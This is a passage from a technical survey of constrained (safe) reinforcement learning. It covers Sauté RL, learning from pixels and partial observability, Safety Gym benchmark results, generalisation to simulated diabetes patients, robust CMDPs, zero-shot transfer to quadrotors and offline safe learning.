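$$\tilde R(s,z,a) = \begin{cases} R(s,a) & \text{if } z \ge 0, \\ -n & \text{if } z < 0, \end{cases}$$

where $n$ is a large penalty. (Sootla and colleagues minimise a task cost instead of maximising a reward, which comes to the same thing.) Since cost is never negative, an episode that goes over its limit can't come back under it. Checking $z$ at every step therefore enforces the limit on the whole episode.

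The result is an ordinary MDP with a slightly larger state, so any standard algorithm can solve it. Sootla and colleagues implemented the change as a wrapper around the simulator and barely changed the algorithms. They divided $z$ by the limit $d$ so that it always starts at 1. Canary and UCP, the two methods that restrict bad episodes directly, also give the policy a record of past cost.

The guarantee applies to an infinite penalty. If the best policy under that penalty has a finite score, it stays within the limit with probability 1 and earns at least as much as any other policy that does. With a finite penalty $n$, the Bellman equation holds and an optimal policy needs only $s$ and $z$ as inputs. As $n$ grows, the optimal values approach those of the infinite-penalty problem.

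If the penalty is finite, risking a violation can still be worthwhile. Suppose a risky action near the end of an episode earns 4 extra reward and has a 1% chance of exhausting the budget with one step to go. With $n = 200$, the expected penalty is 2, so the robot takes the risk, whereas with $n = 1{,}000$ it is 10 and the robot does not. The designer therefore still has to choose the size of a penalty, although this one applies only after the budget has run out.

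The modified reward also gives the robot no reason to leave the hazard it is in once $z$ is below zero, because it then receives $-n$ at every step whatever it does. This may be acceptable if any violation counts as total failure, but it is a serious weakness if forty hazard steps are much worse than six.

### How well Sauté RL worked

Sootla and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds and generally tested it on 100 trajectories. In a task where a pendulum must swing upright while avoiding an unsafe angle, Sauté versions of PPO, TRPO and SAC (soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses old data) stayed within the budget on every test trajectory, but the Lagrangian versions and CPO did not. The paper describes the Sauté policies as safe with probability 1. The test can't establish this, because a policy that breaks the limit in 3% of episodes still has about a 5% chance of completing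 100 episodes without a violation.

Average cost can be misleading. On a double pendulum, Lagrangian TRPO and CPO learned to favour the task from some starting positions and safety from others. They met the cost limit on average, but costs varied widely between episodes.

In the same task, when the researchers removed $z$ from the state but kept the penalty, costs fell far below the limit and task performance dropped sharply. The policy could not observe its remaining budget, so it had to be cautious all the time. Removing $z$ did little damage in the single-pendulum task, because all test episodes began in nearly the same position and the budget followed a similar course each time.

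In Safety Gym, a few Sauté trajectories exceeded the cost budget of 20. Most Sauté trajectories earned as much reward as Lagrangian TRPO's, but a few very cautious ones lowered the average. Lagrangian TRPO and CPO performed better on average but regularly exceeded the budget. This is partly because Sootla and colleagues set the budget to the average cost of an unconstrained agent, so a method that limits only the average cost needed to reduce it very little.

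The penalty was fairly easy to set. On the double pendulum, raising $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of bad episodes, but values of 10,000 and above produced some new ones. Sootla and colleagues attribute the new ones to numerical problems, since the ordinary task cost is between 0 and 1 per step.

Because the limit enters only as the starting value of $z$, a designer can change it after training. Policies trained with a limit of 60 performed about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those limits, except that some trajectories exceeded the limit. Training with random limits between 5 and 100 produced safer policies than training at 60 alone. Sootla and colleagues did not address problems with several constraints, and their method does nothing to prevent violations during training.

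### Physical properties that no sensor reports

Two floors can look identical to the robot and still require different actions. On a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.5, a robot moving at 1 metre per second can stop in about 0.1 metres, well short of a hazard 0.3 metres ahead. On a wet floor with a coefficient of 0.1, it needs about 0.5 metres and slides into the hazard. The robot observes the same 60 numbers in both cases when it has to decide.

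If friction never changes, the vector can omit it, because it is a fixed part of the transition function and the policy learns braking distances that suit it. If friction differs between episodes, it belongs to the state, and a policy that uses only the current readings has to adopt one compromise for all floors. That compromise may be safe on dry floors and well over the cost limit on wet ones, yet still satisfy the limit in expectation if wet floors are rare enough in training.

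Safety-Gymnasium lets researchers change properties such as the density of objects, but the documented observation does not include density. A box the robot has to push may therefore be heavier than before, with no sign of the change until the robot touches the box.

The robot could often infer such properties from experience. If it brakes and the velocimeter reading barely changes, the floor is slippery. A policy needs some memory to make this inference, because it has to compare a command with the readings that follow. A policy without memory keeps acting as if the friction were the same as in training, and the resulting drop in performance can be measured when the physics changes after training.

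### When the sensors miss part of the world

The general model for missing information is the *constrained partially observable Markov decision process*. Reward and cost still depend on the environment's state $s$, but the agent receives only an observation $o$ drawn with probability $X(o|s)$. The best action can now depend on everything the agent has observed and done, so the policy becomes $\pi(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_t,\,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})$. The limit on expected total cost is unchanged.

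An agent that knows the model can compress this history into a *belief*, which is the probability it assigns to each possible state. After action $a$ and new observation $o'$, the belief $b$ becomes

$$b'(s') \;\propto\; X(o'|s') \sum_s P(s'|s,a)\,b(s).$$

The sum predicts where the agent might be now, and the first factor favours the states that fit the new observation.

In the earlier example of two corridors that look the same from inside, one is clear and the other has a hazard that costs 20 to cross. The robot is initially equally likely to be in either. On the way in, it passes a sign that its camera detects 90% of the time near the clear corridor and 10% of the time near the other. If the camera detects the sign, a robot with memory can assign a probability of 0.9 to being in the clear corridor, so its expected cost is 2. For a robot that uses only its current view and has no other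 clue, the expected cost is 10.

With a limit of 2 and the sign in view, the robot with memory could go in, but its total would still be 20 one time in ten. Under partial observability, the expected total averages over what the robot doesn't know as well as over chance events, so a policy can meet the limit on average and still far exceed it whenever the robot's best guess is wrong.

### Safe SLAC

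Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022) built an agent that observes Safety Gym only through 64-by-64-pixel colour images from a camera on the robot, which they describe in *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*. Each image contains 12,288 numbers but doesn't show what is behind the robot or hidden by an object. Their method, Safe SLAC, extends the stochastic latent actor-critic algorithm.

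A learned model turns the sequence of images and actions into a *latent state* of 232 numbers, which does the job of a belief. After each step, the model updates the latent state from the new image, the last action and the previous latent state. Training rewards the model for predicting four things well:

- the next image;
- the next reward;
- whether the next step has a cost;
- the next latent state, before it has seen the next image.

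Hogewind and colleagues add cost prediction, which encourages the latent state to retain signs of danger that a model trained only on images and rewards might discard.

The reward critic, the cost critic and the policy all take this latent state as input. The original algorithm gave the policy a short history of images and actions instead. In the one task where Hogewind and colleagues compared the two versions, both ended up safe, and the one using the latent state earned more reward. The policy update is Lagrangian, with a bonus for randomness to encourage exploration. Safe SLAC solves the memory problem and still uses one representation for both reward and cost.

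An earlier Lagrangian method adjusted $\lambda$ using the cost critic's average prediction. Hogewind and colleagues found that the critic's bias was large enough to prevent the agent from learning safe policies, and they could not correct it with standard remedies. They therefore updated $\lambda$ from the actual cost of each training episode, though the critic still influences which actions the policy prefers.

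Safe SLAC was tested on six Safety Gym tasks with a cost limit of 25 and three random seeds, and compared mainly with LAMBDA, which also learns from images. LAMBDA samples several plausible models of the environment and trains its critics on the worst cost and the best reward among them.

| Task | Result for Safe SLAC |
|---|---|
| Point and wheeled robot, fewer hazards | more reward than LAMBDA |
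| Point, more hazards | about 40% more data than LAMBDA to reach the same reward, then further improvement |
| Four-legged robot | much more reward than the other methods, cost slightly over the limit |
| Point pushing a box | within the limit, very little reward |

Training on one million steps of the simplest Point task took 10 hours and 14 minutes, compared with 13 hours and 20 minutes for LAMBDA on the same hardware.

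The box task shows the effect of missing information most directly. While the robot pushes the box, the box blocks the camera, and the agent has to rely on its latent state for everything else. LAMBDA earned little reward there, whereas agents with lidar did much better. The lidar agents also had a simpler input, so the blocked view may not explain the whole difference.

On the four-legged robot, tripling the step size for $\lambda$ lowered the cost considerably and reduced the reward. The agent is evidently sensitive to this setting, but the paper gives it as $2\times10^{-6}$ in the text and $2\times10^{-4}$ in the list of settings, so anyone reproducing the result would have to find out which value the experiments used. Safe SLAC also offers no protection early in training, which begins with 60,000 steps of random actions to collect images for the model.

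### Predicting danger from nearby features

Safe SLAC learns its own summary of what the robot sees. Wachi, Wei and Sui (2021), in *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations*, start from given features and assume a simple link between those features and danger. Their algorithm, SPO-LF, also has a stricter aim. The robot must never enter a location $s$ whose safety value $g(s)$, a number between 0 and 1, is below a threshold $h$.

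The robot's sensors give it a list of features $\phi_s$ for every location within range, such as the distances from there to the goal and the hazards. The robot learns the reward and safety values only where it stands, with some noise. To predict them elsewhere, SPO-LF assumes

$$r(s) = \mu_r(\phi_s^\top \theta_r), \qquad g(s) = \mu_g(\phi_s^\top \theta_g),$$

where $\theta_r$ and $\theta_g$ are unknown weights and $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are known increasing functions. The weights are the same everywhere, so what the robot learns near one hazard applies to the next.

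SPO-LF puts a margin of error around each prediction. The margin is narrow if the robot has visited places with similar features and wide if it hasn't. With a threshold of $h = 0.5$, a location with a predicted safety of 0.7 and a margin of 0.1 passes, because even the low end is 0.6. With a margin of 0.3, the low end is 0.4 and the location fails. For a location the sensors haven't covered, the low end is always 0, so the robot won't go there. SPO-LF also requires a safe path to each location and a safe path back.

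The robot heads for the most promising reward among the places that pass. Wachi and colleagues found that it often got stuck when the most attractive place hadn't passed yet, so in that case SPO-LF sends it to safe places with uncertain predictions. Visiting them narrows the margins and can make more places pass.

Wachi and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every location the robot visits is safe. The proof assumes that the equations above are correct, that the robot starts in a known safe area with enough initial data, and that each action has a known, certain result. Very few robots satisfy the last condition, though they say that extending the method to unknown transitions would not be difficult.

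The first experiment used a 25-by-25 grid with five random features per square. SPO-LF took no unsafe actions, while a version that ignored safety averaged 3.4 and random movement averaged 49. A wider field of view made learning faster. The simulator generated rewards and safety values from the same kind of equation that SPO-LF assumes, so this experiment could not test how SPO-LF performs when the equation is wrong.

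In Safety Gym, the features came from lidar readings, and the researchers divided the floor into a 50 by 50 grid. Over 200 runs, SPO-LF learned about as fast as CPO and the Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO. It again took no unsafe actions, while the other three took some as they learned. SPO-LF had an advantage in this comparison because it plans on a grid with known movements, whereas the others have to learn how to drive and aim only to limit total cost. Wachi and colleagues say their method is still far from practical for continuous states and actions.

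SPO-LF uses the same features to predict reward and safety, but with separate weights. Wachi and colleagues count the shared features as an advantage, because a visit that improves the reward prediction also improves the safety prediction. An earlier method had to explore for reward and safety separately. A design that gives reward and safety different inputs would lose some of this benefit.

### The joint state of several agents

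"Global" has two meanings in this field. For a single robot, it means all of the robot's own sensor readings taken together, which Safety-Gymnasium calls local because they cover only the robot's surroundings. In multi-agent research, the global state describes all the agents and their environment, and each agent usually observes only part of it.

A limit on the team's cost is hard to meet under those conditions, because the cost can depend on what several agents do at once. Suppose two robots approach a blind crossing and collide only if both go. If they follow the same rule and can't communicate, each can go at most one time in ten to keep the chance of a collision within 1%. If each tells the other what it intends, one of them can go every time. In *DeCOM*, Yang, Jin and colleagues study teams that have to keep their average cost under a limit while each agent acts on its own observation.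 In one of their tasks, the cost is the largest difference between the distances any two agents have travelled, which no agent can work out from its own movements. In their method, each agent proposes an action, shares it with its neighbours, and adjusts it after receiving their proposals. This gives the agents some of the information they lack, but an agent still can't see how much a distant teammate is adding to the team's cost.

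## How well the limit is kept in training and after the environment changes

A policy may exceed its cost limit because training never brought the cost down far enough, or because the environment changed afterwards. Published results mostly concern the first cause, since researchers usually test a policy in the same environment they trained it in.

### Safety Gym in 2019

Ray and colleagues compared the classical methods on 18 constrained Safety Gym environments, which combine three robots (a wheeled robot, a four-legged robot and Point), three tasks (reaching a goal, pressing a button and pushing a box) and two densities of hazards. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, and the limit was an average of 25 steps with unsafe contact per episode, or 2.5%. Training lasted 10 million steps for Point and the wheeled robot and 100 million for the four-legged robot, with three random seeds per environment.

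The algorithms were PPO and TRPO, which ignore cost; their Lagrangian versions; and CPO. The table gives each result as a fraction of PPO's, averaged over all 18 environments. "Excess cost" is how far the final average cost exceeded the limit of 25. For example, if PPO averaged 75 unsafe steps per episode, 50 over the limit, a score of 0.5 would mean 25 over the limit, or 50 unsafe steps.

| Method | Reward | Excess cost | Cost per step over all of training |
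|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

The Lagrangian methods eliminated nearly all of the excess cost but lost at least two thirds of the reward. CPO kept most of the reward, but more than half of the excess cost remained. Ray and colleagues rank any policy that breaks the limit below every policy that keeps it, so the Lagrangian methods ranked above CPO.

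This contradicted the original CPO experiments, in which CPO tracked the limit closely and a Lagrangian method did worse. Ray and colleagues attribute the difference to approximation errors in CPO and infer that Safety Gym is harder than the earlier test tasks. They also left out the learned failure predictor that the original experiments used to penalise the robot for approaching danger, which may account for part of the difference. They tuned every algorithm by hand and warn that the results don't show the best each one can do.

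The averages include some poor results. On the four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian earned none of PPO's reward and TRPO-Lagrangian earned 5%. Ordinary PPO could make this robot walk, and the Lagrangian methods could keep simpler robots safe, but no constrained method learned to make this robot walk safely. CPO's excess cost on it was slightly higher than PPO's. The two Lagrangian methods also gave up more reward when there were more hazards, earning 35% and 51% of PPO's reward on the sparser floors but only 13% and 15% on the denser ones.

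The last column covers the whole of training, including early policies that far exceeded the limit. Ray and colleagues argue that algorithms of this type can reduce this cost only to a certain point, because they discard old data and must keep encountering unsafe events to learn from them.

These results include a mild form of generalisation, because the layout changes with every episode and 10 million steps cover 10,000 different layouts. But all the layouts come from the same distribution, and the physics never changes. Ray and colleagues did not set aside a different kind of layout for testing.

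### Eight methods on simulated patients

More recently, *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) compared eight constrained methods for diabetes treatment, training them in a simulator of how a patient's body handles sugar and insulin. Every five minutes, the agent recommends an insulin dose and an amount of carbohydrate to eat, aiming to keep blood glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. Too much insulin makes glucose fall too low, which is the more immediate danger, and too little lets it climb too high.

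The cost at each step measures risk, which rises as glucose moves out of the safe range and rises faster on the low side. The main part of the reward is the predicted reduction in this risk over the next two hours, compared with doing nothing. Actions that increase the reward therefore usually reduce the cost too, unlike in Safety Gym, where the shortest way to the goal often runs through a hazard.

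Kwon and colleagues covered three treatment settings (type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, and type 2 diabetes with and without a pump) and three age groups. For each of the nine combinations, they trained every algorithm on one simulated patient for 5 million steps, or about 17,000 simulated days, with a cost limit of 100 per one-day episode. They used three random seeds, kept most of OmniSafe's default settings and tuned only the learning rates.

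They then tested each policy on nine new patients without further training. The table shows the average percentage of time in the safe range and a clinical risk index (lower is better). RCPO is Reward Constrained Policy Optimization, the early Lagrangian method.

| Method | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, unseen patients | Change in points | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, unseen patients |
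|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.36% | 77.70% | −11.66 | 3.27 | 5.88 |
| FOCOPS | 88.08% | 75.42% | −12.66 | 3.50 | 6.27 |
| CPO | 87.28% | 76.73% | −10.55 | 4.09 | 5.72 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.29% | 75.20% | −10.09 | 4.07 | 6.23 |
| CRPO | 84.94% | 74.50% | −10.45 | 4.12 | 6.14 |
| RCPO | 82.98% | 74.09% | −8.89 | 4.70 | 6.40 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.79% | 74.43% | −8.37 | 4.80 | 6.60 |
| PCPO | 36.74% | 38.75% | +2.01 | 20.34 | 19.97 |

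On the training patient, seven of the eight methods kept glucose in range 83% to 89% of the time. The two-point gap between CPO and PPO-Lagrangian is small, given that the standard deviation between seeds was about two points for CPO and four for PPO-Lagrangian. CPO's clear disadvantage in Safety Gym did not reappear here, so neither family of methods is better at every task.

PCPO failed even on the patient it was trained on. Kwon and colleagues call this a failure of training, not of generalisation, and PCPO's small improvement on unseen patients means little. PCPO had worked well in its designers' experiments, so the settings or the implementation may be at fault.

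The other seven methods all did 8 to 13 points worse on unseen patients. For CPO, time outside the safe range rose from about 3.1 hours a day to 5.6. Among the unseen patients, low glucose was more common than high glucose for all seven methods in every treatment setting, so most of the errors were of the more dangerous kind.

Changing the patient affected the results more than changing the algorithm. The seven working methods differed by at most 6.6 points on the training patient and 3.6 points on unseen patients, but each lost at least 8 points when moved from the training patient to unseen ones. Choosing the best method in training would therefore have given little protection against the change of patient.

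The exact size of the drop is less certain. Kwon and colleagues also report results for unseen patients by treatment setting, and these average about 80% for CPO and 79% for PPO-Lagrangian, several points above the overall figures in the table. They do not explain the difference. With the higher figures, the drops would be about 7 and 6.5 points instead of more than 10.

### Why the policies did worse on new patients

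The patients differ in properties such as insulin sensitivity (how far a given dose lowers glucose) and how quickly they absorb food. The agent observes 14 numbers, including a noisy glucose reading, its recent trend, the insulin still active, the time of day and the next scheduled meal. None of them measures insulin sensitivity. As with the robot on an unexpectedly wet floor, two patients can produce the same observation but need different doses.

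The observation contains some clues about insulin sensitivity. For example, a patient whose glucose falls unusually fast with little active insulin is probably sensitive to insulin. But training on one patient does not teach a policy to use this clue, because the sensitivity varies little during training. Training on several patients might have taught the policy to use it. Kwon and colleagues deliberately trained on one patient to represent the shortage of data in real deployments, so their results do not show how much a more varied training set would help.

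The new patients may also be harder to treat. The study has no policy trained on each new patient as a reference, so its results can't separate this difficulty from a failure to transfer. Difficulty can't explain everything, though, because a filter that Kwon and colleagues added at test time improved glucose control for many of these patients without retraining the policies.

The longer test episodes probably didn't cause the gap between the two columns. Training episodes lasted one day and test episodes lasted seven, which could have let errors build up, but Kwon and colleagues appear to have measured the training patient over seven days as well.

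The study's evidence about the CMDP constraint is also indirect. Kwon and colleagues plot average cost per episode during training, but compare the training patient with unseen patients by time in range and clinical risk. They found that cost and clinical risk tend to move together, so a higher risk index suggests a higher cost. But the comparison doesn't show whether the policies exceeded the cost limit of 100 on new patients, or by how much.

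All eight methods use a single policy that takes the whole observation as input, and the experiment has no comparison with a policy that handles reward and cost separately. It therefore can't show whether using a single policy caused the drop. It also isn't obvious how a designer would divide the observation, because the glucose reading matters for both reward and cost, and no division of the 14 numbers would add the missing insulin sensitivity. The study shows that good control of one patient did not carry over to others, which any theory of generalisation has to account for, but it does not isolate the cause.

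### Why the guarantee lapses

Even a perfect training algorithm would not have guaranteed safety on the new patients. The expected cost $J_C(\pi)$ depends on the transition function $P$ as well as the policy, so a more explicit notation is $J_C(\pi;P)$. Training can establish that $J_C(\pi;P) \le d$ in the environment where the agent learned, but this does not imply that $J_C(\pi;P') \le d$ in an environment with a different transition function $P'$.

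Suppose the wheeled robot brakes in front of a hazard ten times per episode. On the training floor it overshoots one time in ten and then spends five steps in the hazard, so its expected cost is 5, exactly the limit. On a wetter floor it overshoots three times in ten, so the same policy has an expected cost of 15, even though the cost function is still correct and the robot detects every hazard.

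The difference in expected cost between two environments is exactly

$$J_C(\pi;P') - J_C(\pi;P) = \gamma \sum_{s,a} x_{P'}(s,a) \sum_{s'} \big(P'(s'|s,a) - P(s'|s,a)\big)\, V_C^{\pi,P}(s'),$$

where $x_{P'}$ is the policy's occupancy measure in the new environment and $V_C^{\pi,P}$ is its expected future cost in the old one. The inner sum measures how far the change shifts the agent towards states with a high future cost. The outer sum weights this by how often the agent is in a position for it to matter. A change in friction therefore does little harm in the middle of an empty floor and a lot beside a hazard that the robot passes often.

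Small changes can add up. Suppose that the robot never entered a hazard in training, but that each step on the new floor carries a 1% chance of sliding into a pit that it can't leave. If every step in the pit costs 1 and the discount is 0.99, the expected discounted cost rises from 0 to about 50, half the highest possible total. In general, if $P$ and $P'$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation for every state and action, and the cost per step is between 0 and 1, the change is at most

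$$\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ this is 99, nearly the whole range of possible costs. As with the CPO bound, dividing by $(1-\gamma)^2$ makes the result too loose to guarantee much.

A well-optimised policy is especially likely to break the limit when the environment changes. If the limit restricts the policy at all, the optimal policy normally uses the whole cost allowance, as it does at the junction between the fast and slow routes. Any change that slightly raises the cost of the same behaviour then puts the policy over the limit.

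### Planning for the worst case

One response is to require the limit to hold in every environment that the designer considers plausible. A *robust CMDP* replaces the single transition function with an *uncertainty set* $\mathcal{P}$ and asks for

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}} J_R(\pi;P) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{P\in\mathcal{P}} J_C(\pi;P) \le d.$$

If the real environment is in $\mathcal{P}$, a policy that satisfies this constraint is within the limit there too.

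The protection reduces reward. Suppose the fast route at the junction still earns 10 and has a cost of 4 on a dry floor, but has a higher cost on a wet one. The slow route still earns 6 at no cost. The robot can't tell which floor it is on. The table compares four ways of choosing how often it takes the fast route, with a cost limit of 1.

| What the designer plans for | Probability of the fast route | Expected reward | Expected cost if the fast route costs 4 | ...if it costs 8 | ...if it costs 16 |
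|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 4 | 0.25 | 7.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 4 or 8, equally often, limit on the average | 0.167 | 6.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| At worst 8 | 0.125 | 6.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| At worst 16 | 0.063 | 6.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The second row corresponds to *domain randomisation*, which varies the simulator's physics between training episodes. The policy then meets the limit on average over the floors but exceeds it on the wet ones. Kwon and colleagues note that research on this technique has mostly measured whether it preserves reward rather than safety.

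The robust policies in the last two rows stay within the limit on every floor they plan for, but they leave half or three quarters of the permitted cost unused when the floor is dry. A robot that updates its multiplier after deployment could settle at the right frequency for each floor, but it would first have to measure its costs and exceed the limit for a while. A robust policy needs no adjustment period, but it is more cautious than necessary on every ordinary floor. If the slow route could also incur a cost of 2 in the worst case, no robust policy would exist.

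Designers usually build the uncertainty set around a simulator. For each state and action, the set contains every distribution over next states within some distance of the simulator's distribution. If that distance is the KL divergence from the simulator's distribution, an outcome with zero probability in the simulator also has zero probability under every distribution in the set. So if the robot never slides in the simulator, the robust policy isn't prepared for sliding, however large the permitted distance is.

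The usual sets also let the worst case vary independently for each state and action, a property called *rectangularity*. Without an assumption of this kind, computing a policy's worst-case cost is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general. But a real patient's insulin sensitivity stays roughly the same all day, whereas a rectangular set also includes an imaginary patient whose body responds in the most harmful way at every moment. The policy then gives up reward to guard against combinations that never occur.

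### Solving a robust CMDP

The Lagrangian approach can fail here because a robust CMDP can have a duality gap even when a strictly feasible policy exists. In *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) explain that the proof of a zero gap in a standard CMDP relies on averaging the visit counts of two policies to get those of a third. In a robust CMDP, each policy has its own worst-case environment, so the averaged counts may not correspond to any policy.

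Reward and cost can also be worst in different environments. A robot may get the least reward on a floor where its wheels spin and it barely moves, and incur the most cost on a floor where it slides. An ordinary Lagrangian method optimises the single objective $R - \lambda C$, even though no one floor is the worst for both reward and cost.

Ganguly and colleagues avoid the multiplier. Their objective is a task cost to minimise instead of a reward to maximise. If $J_0(\pi)$ is the worst-case task cost and $J_C(\pi)$ the worst-case safety cost, they solve

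$$\min_\pi \; \max\left\{ \frac{J_0(\pi)}{\kappa},\; J_C(\pi) - d \right\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a large constant. With a discount of 0.99 and a task cost of at most 1 per step, $J_0$ is never above 100. Setting $\kappa = 200$ keeps the first term at or below 0.5. Whenever the safety cost exceeds the limit by more than 0.5, the second term is larger and the algorithm reduces the safety cost. When the policy is within the limit, the second term is zero or negative, so the algorithm works on the task. This resembles CRPO's switching, with worst-case values in place of ordinary ones.

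An exact solution to the problem may exceed the limit slightly. To remove the excess, Ganguly and colleagues aim for a tighter limit, $d - \xi$. They prove that the algorithm then finds a feasible policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum after a number of updates proportional to $1/(\xi^2\varepsilon^2)$. The proof assumes that the best policy's worst-case cost is at least $\xi$ below the limit, which is demanding because constrained optima tend to reach the limit. If $\xi$ is unknown, they can guarantee only that the violation is at most $\varepsilon$, after a number of updates proportional to $1/\varepsilon^4$.

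The algorithm also relies on a separate procedure that calculates the worst-case cost of each policy it tries. A competing method uses this procedure more often because it sets a target for the task, finds the policy that comes closest to meeting both the target and the limit, and then repeats the search with a new target. In four small test problems, Ganguly and colleagues' algorithm ran roughly two to six times faster than this method. They report that it found feasible policies with comparable or better task performance. In a pole-balancing task that needed function approximation, it was the only method they tested that stayed feasible.

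These experiments are much smaller than Safety Gym and compare robust methods with one another. They don't show how much reward a robust policy would lose on a robot with 60 sensor readings, or whether an uncertainty set built around one simulated patient would cover the other nine.

### Moving a policy to a different system

One can also calculate how much safety a policy loses when it moves to a particular new environment, instead of planning for every plausible one. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2026) does this for machines such as a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four propellers. "Zero-shot" means the policy gets no further training after the move.

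A quadrotor moves sideways by tilting. Its tilt affects its position and velocity, but they don't affect how it tilts. Rabiei and colleagues use this to train the policy in a simplified model. There, the policy observes only position and velocity, and chooses a thrust and a tilt that the aircraft adopts instantly. On the full system, a conventional controller turns the aircraft towards the requested tilt, which takes time.

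The policy trains as an ordinary CMDP with a cost of 1 for every step outside the safe region and a limit of $\delta$ on the expected total. As in the earlier conversion of a chance constraint into a cost limit, this keeps the simplified aircraft safe for the whole flight with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. On the full system, the probability of a safe flight is at least

$$1 - \delta - \frac{L}{1-\alpha}\,(e_0 + \beta D).$$

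Here $e_0$ is the initial difference between the requested and actual tilt, $\alpha$ is the share of that error that remains after each step, and $\beta$ is the error added by each unit of change in the request. $D$ is an upper bound on the total expected change in the requests over the flight, and $L$ measures how strongly a wrong tilt disturbs the aircraft's movement.

With $\delta = 0.05$, $L = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.2$, $D = 1$ and no initial error, the guaranteed probability of a safe flight falls from 95% to 91% if half the error remains after each step, and to 75% if 90% remains. A designer can therefore improve safety by improving the controller, without retraining the policy. Rabiei and colleagues report that safety in a quadrotor navigation task depended on how well the controller tracked the requested tilt.

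The guarantee weakens on long flights with a lot of steering, because $D$ adds up every change in the requests. With $D = 20$ and half the error remaining after each step, the guaranteed probability is only 15%. The proof also assumes that the simplified model predicts the aircraft's movement perfectly whenever the tilt is right. A heavier load or a different wind pattern would break that assumption, and the formula doesn't cover either case. The result is useful when the simplification is known, such as ignoring the delay in tilting, but it wouldn't have helped with an unknown insulin sensitivity.

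Ray and colleagues suggested two broader tests of transfer in Safety Gym for future research, but reported no results for either. In one, the task stays the same and the safety requirements change, for instance when a robot moves from a sparse floor to a dense one. In the other, the safety requirements stay the same and the robot has to learn a new task, but the further training could make it forget how to stay safe.

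An agent that keeps learning may also be unsafe while it adapts to a change. In *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026), the agent forecasts how much its surroundings are about to change and becomes more cautious in advance if the forecast change is larger than those it has safely recovered from before. In simulated motorway merging with frequently shifting traffic, this mainly reduced violations shortly after each shift. The agent did not use a CMDP method and trained for only 20,000 steps, so the result is weak evidence of how PPO-Lagrangian or CPO would perform. It does show why an average over a long deployment can be misleading, since a policy may bring its average cost back down after causing most of the harm in the first moments on a new road.

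## Learning from a fixed dataset and meeting a limit set later

*Offline learning* trains a policy on a fixed dataset of recorded observations, actions, rewards and costs. The agent never acts during training, which avoids the dangers of trial and error. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* that some methods need fresh experience to adjust a penalty to the policy's current risk, and that nobody can let a car explore unknown actions in real traffic.

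Offline learning keeps the same objective and cost limit. PPO-Lagrangian runs each new policy and counts the hazard steps, whereas an offline learner has to estimate a new policy's expected cost from records of other policies. The first real measurement of that cost comes after deployment.

### Missing actions and missing observations

Two separate errors can push an offline policy over its limit. One comes from actions that the dataset lacks. A cost critic learns by moving its estimate for each recorded step towards

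$$C(s,a) + \gamma\, Q_C(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next recorded state and $a'$ is the action that the new policy would take there. If nobody took $a'$ in a similar state, the critic has to guess its cost. Suppose the recorded robots always slowed down near hazards. Driving at full speed towards one really leads to 10 hazard steps, but the critic guesses 1. The policy looks for high reward and low predicted cost, so it picks full speed. An online learner would drive into the hazard and correct its estimate, but offline nothing ever contradicts the guess.

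Searching for the best action makes this worse, because the search favours missing actions whose costs are underestimated or whose rewards are overestimated. If 20 missing actions each have a true cost of 10, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5, the lowest estimate averages about 0.7. In a Lagrangian method, underestimating the cost also lowers the multiplier, which weakens the penalty on cost.

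The other error comes from observations that the dataset lacks. Even a policy that only imitates recorded actions, and so has no critic to mislead it, can encounter them. Suppose every recorded robot stayed at least half a metre from the hazards. The new robot copies them almost perfectly until a small steering error leaves it 20 centimetres from a hazard and facing it. No recording shows what to do there, and the robot may well keep driving towards the hazard. If each step carries a 1% chance of taking the robot into a situation the data don't cover, the chance of this happening within 100 steps is 63%.

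Keeping the policy close to recorded actions helps with actions missing from the dataset but does not remove the risk from missing observations. Deleting unsafe recordings can increase that risk, because they may contain the only examples of a robot recovering from danger. Both errors can occur even in the environment that produced the data. A change in that environment, such as a wetter floor or a new patient, would add another source of error.

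### Three ways to carry the classical methods over

**BCQ-Lagrangian** keeps the multiplier and restricts the policy to actions like those in the dataset. Its base method, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), trains a generative model to imitate the dataset's actions. In each state, the model proposes several plausible actions, and the algorithm adjusts them slightly and selects one using the critics' estimates. The Lagrangian version favours actions with a high value of $Q_R - \lambda Q_C$. It adjusts $\lambda$ with the PID rule of Stooke and colleagues, but calculates the excess over the limit from the cost critic's estimate because there are no new episodes to measure. If the critic estimates the cost as 15 when the true cost is 40 and the limit is 25, $\lambda$ falls when it should rise.

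**Constraints Penalized Q-learning** (CPQ) identifies actions unlike those in the data and trains the cost critic to give them a high cost, whatever their true cost. The reward critic then counts no future reward from actions whose predicted cost is over the limit. This guards against choosing an unfamiliar action because its cost was underestimated. But if the high cost estimates spread to ordinary actions, few, if any, actions are credited with future reward, and the policy has no useful signal to learn from.

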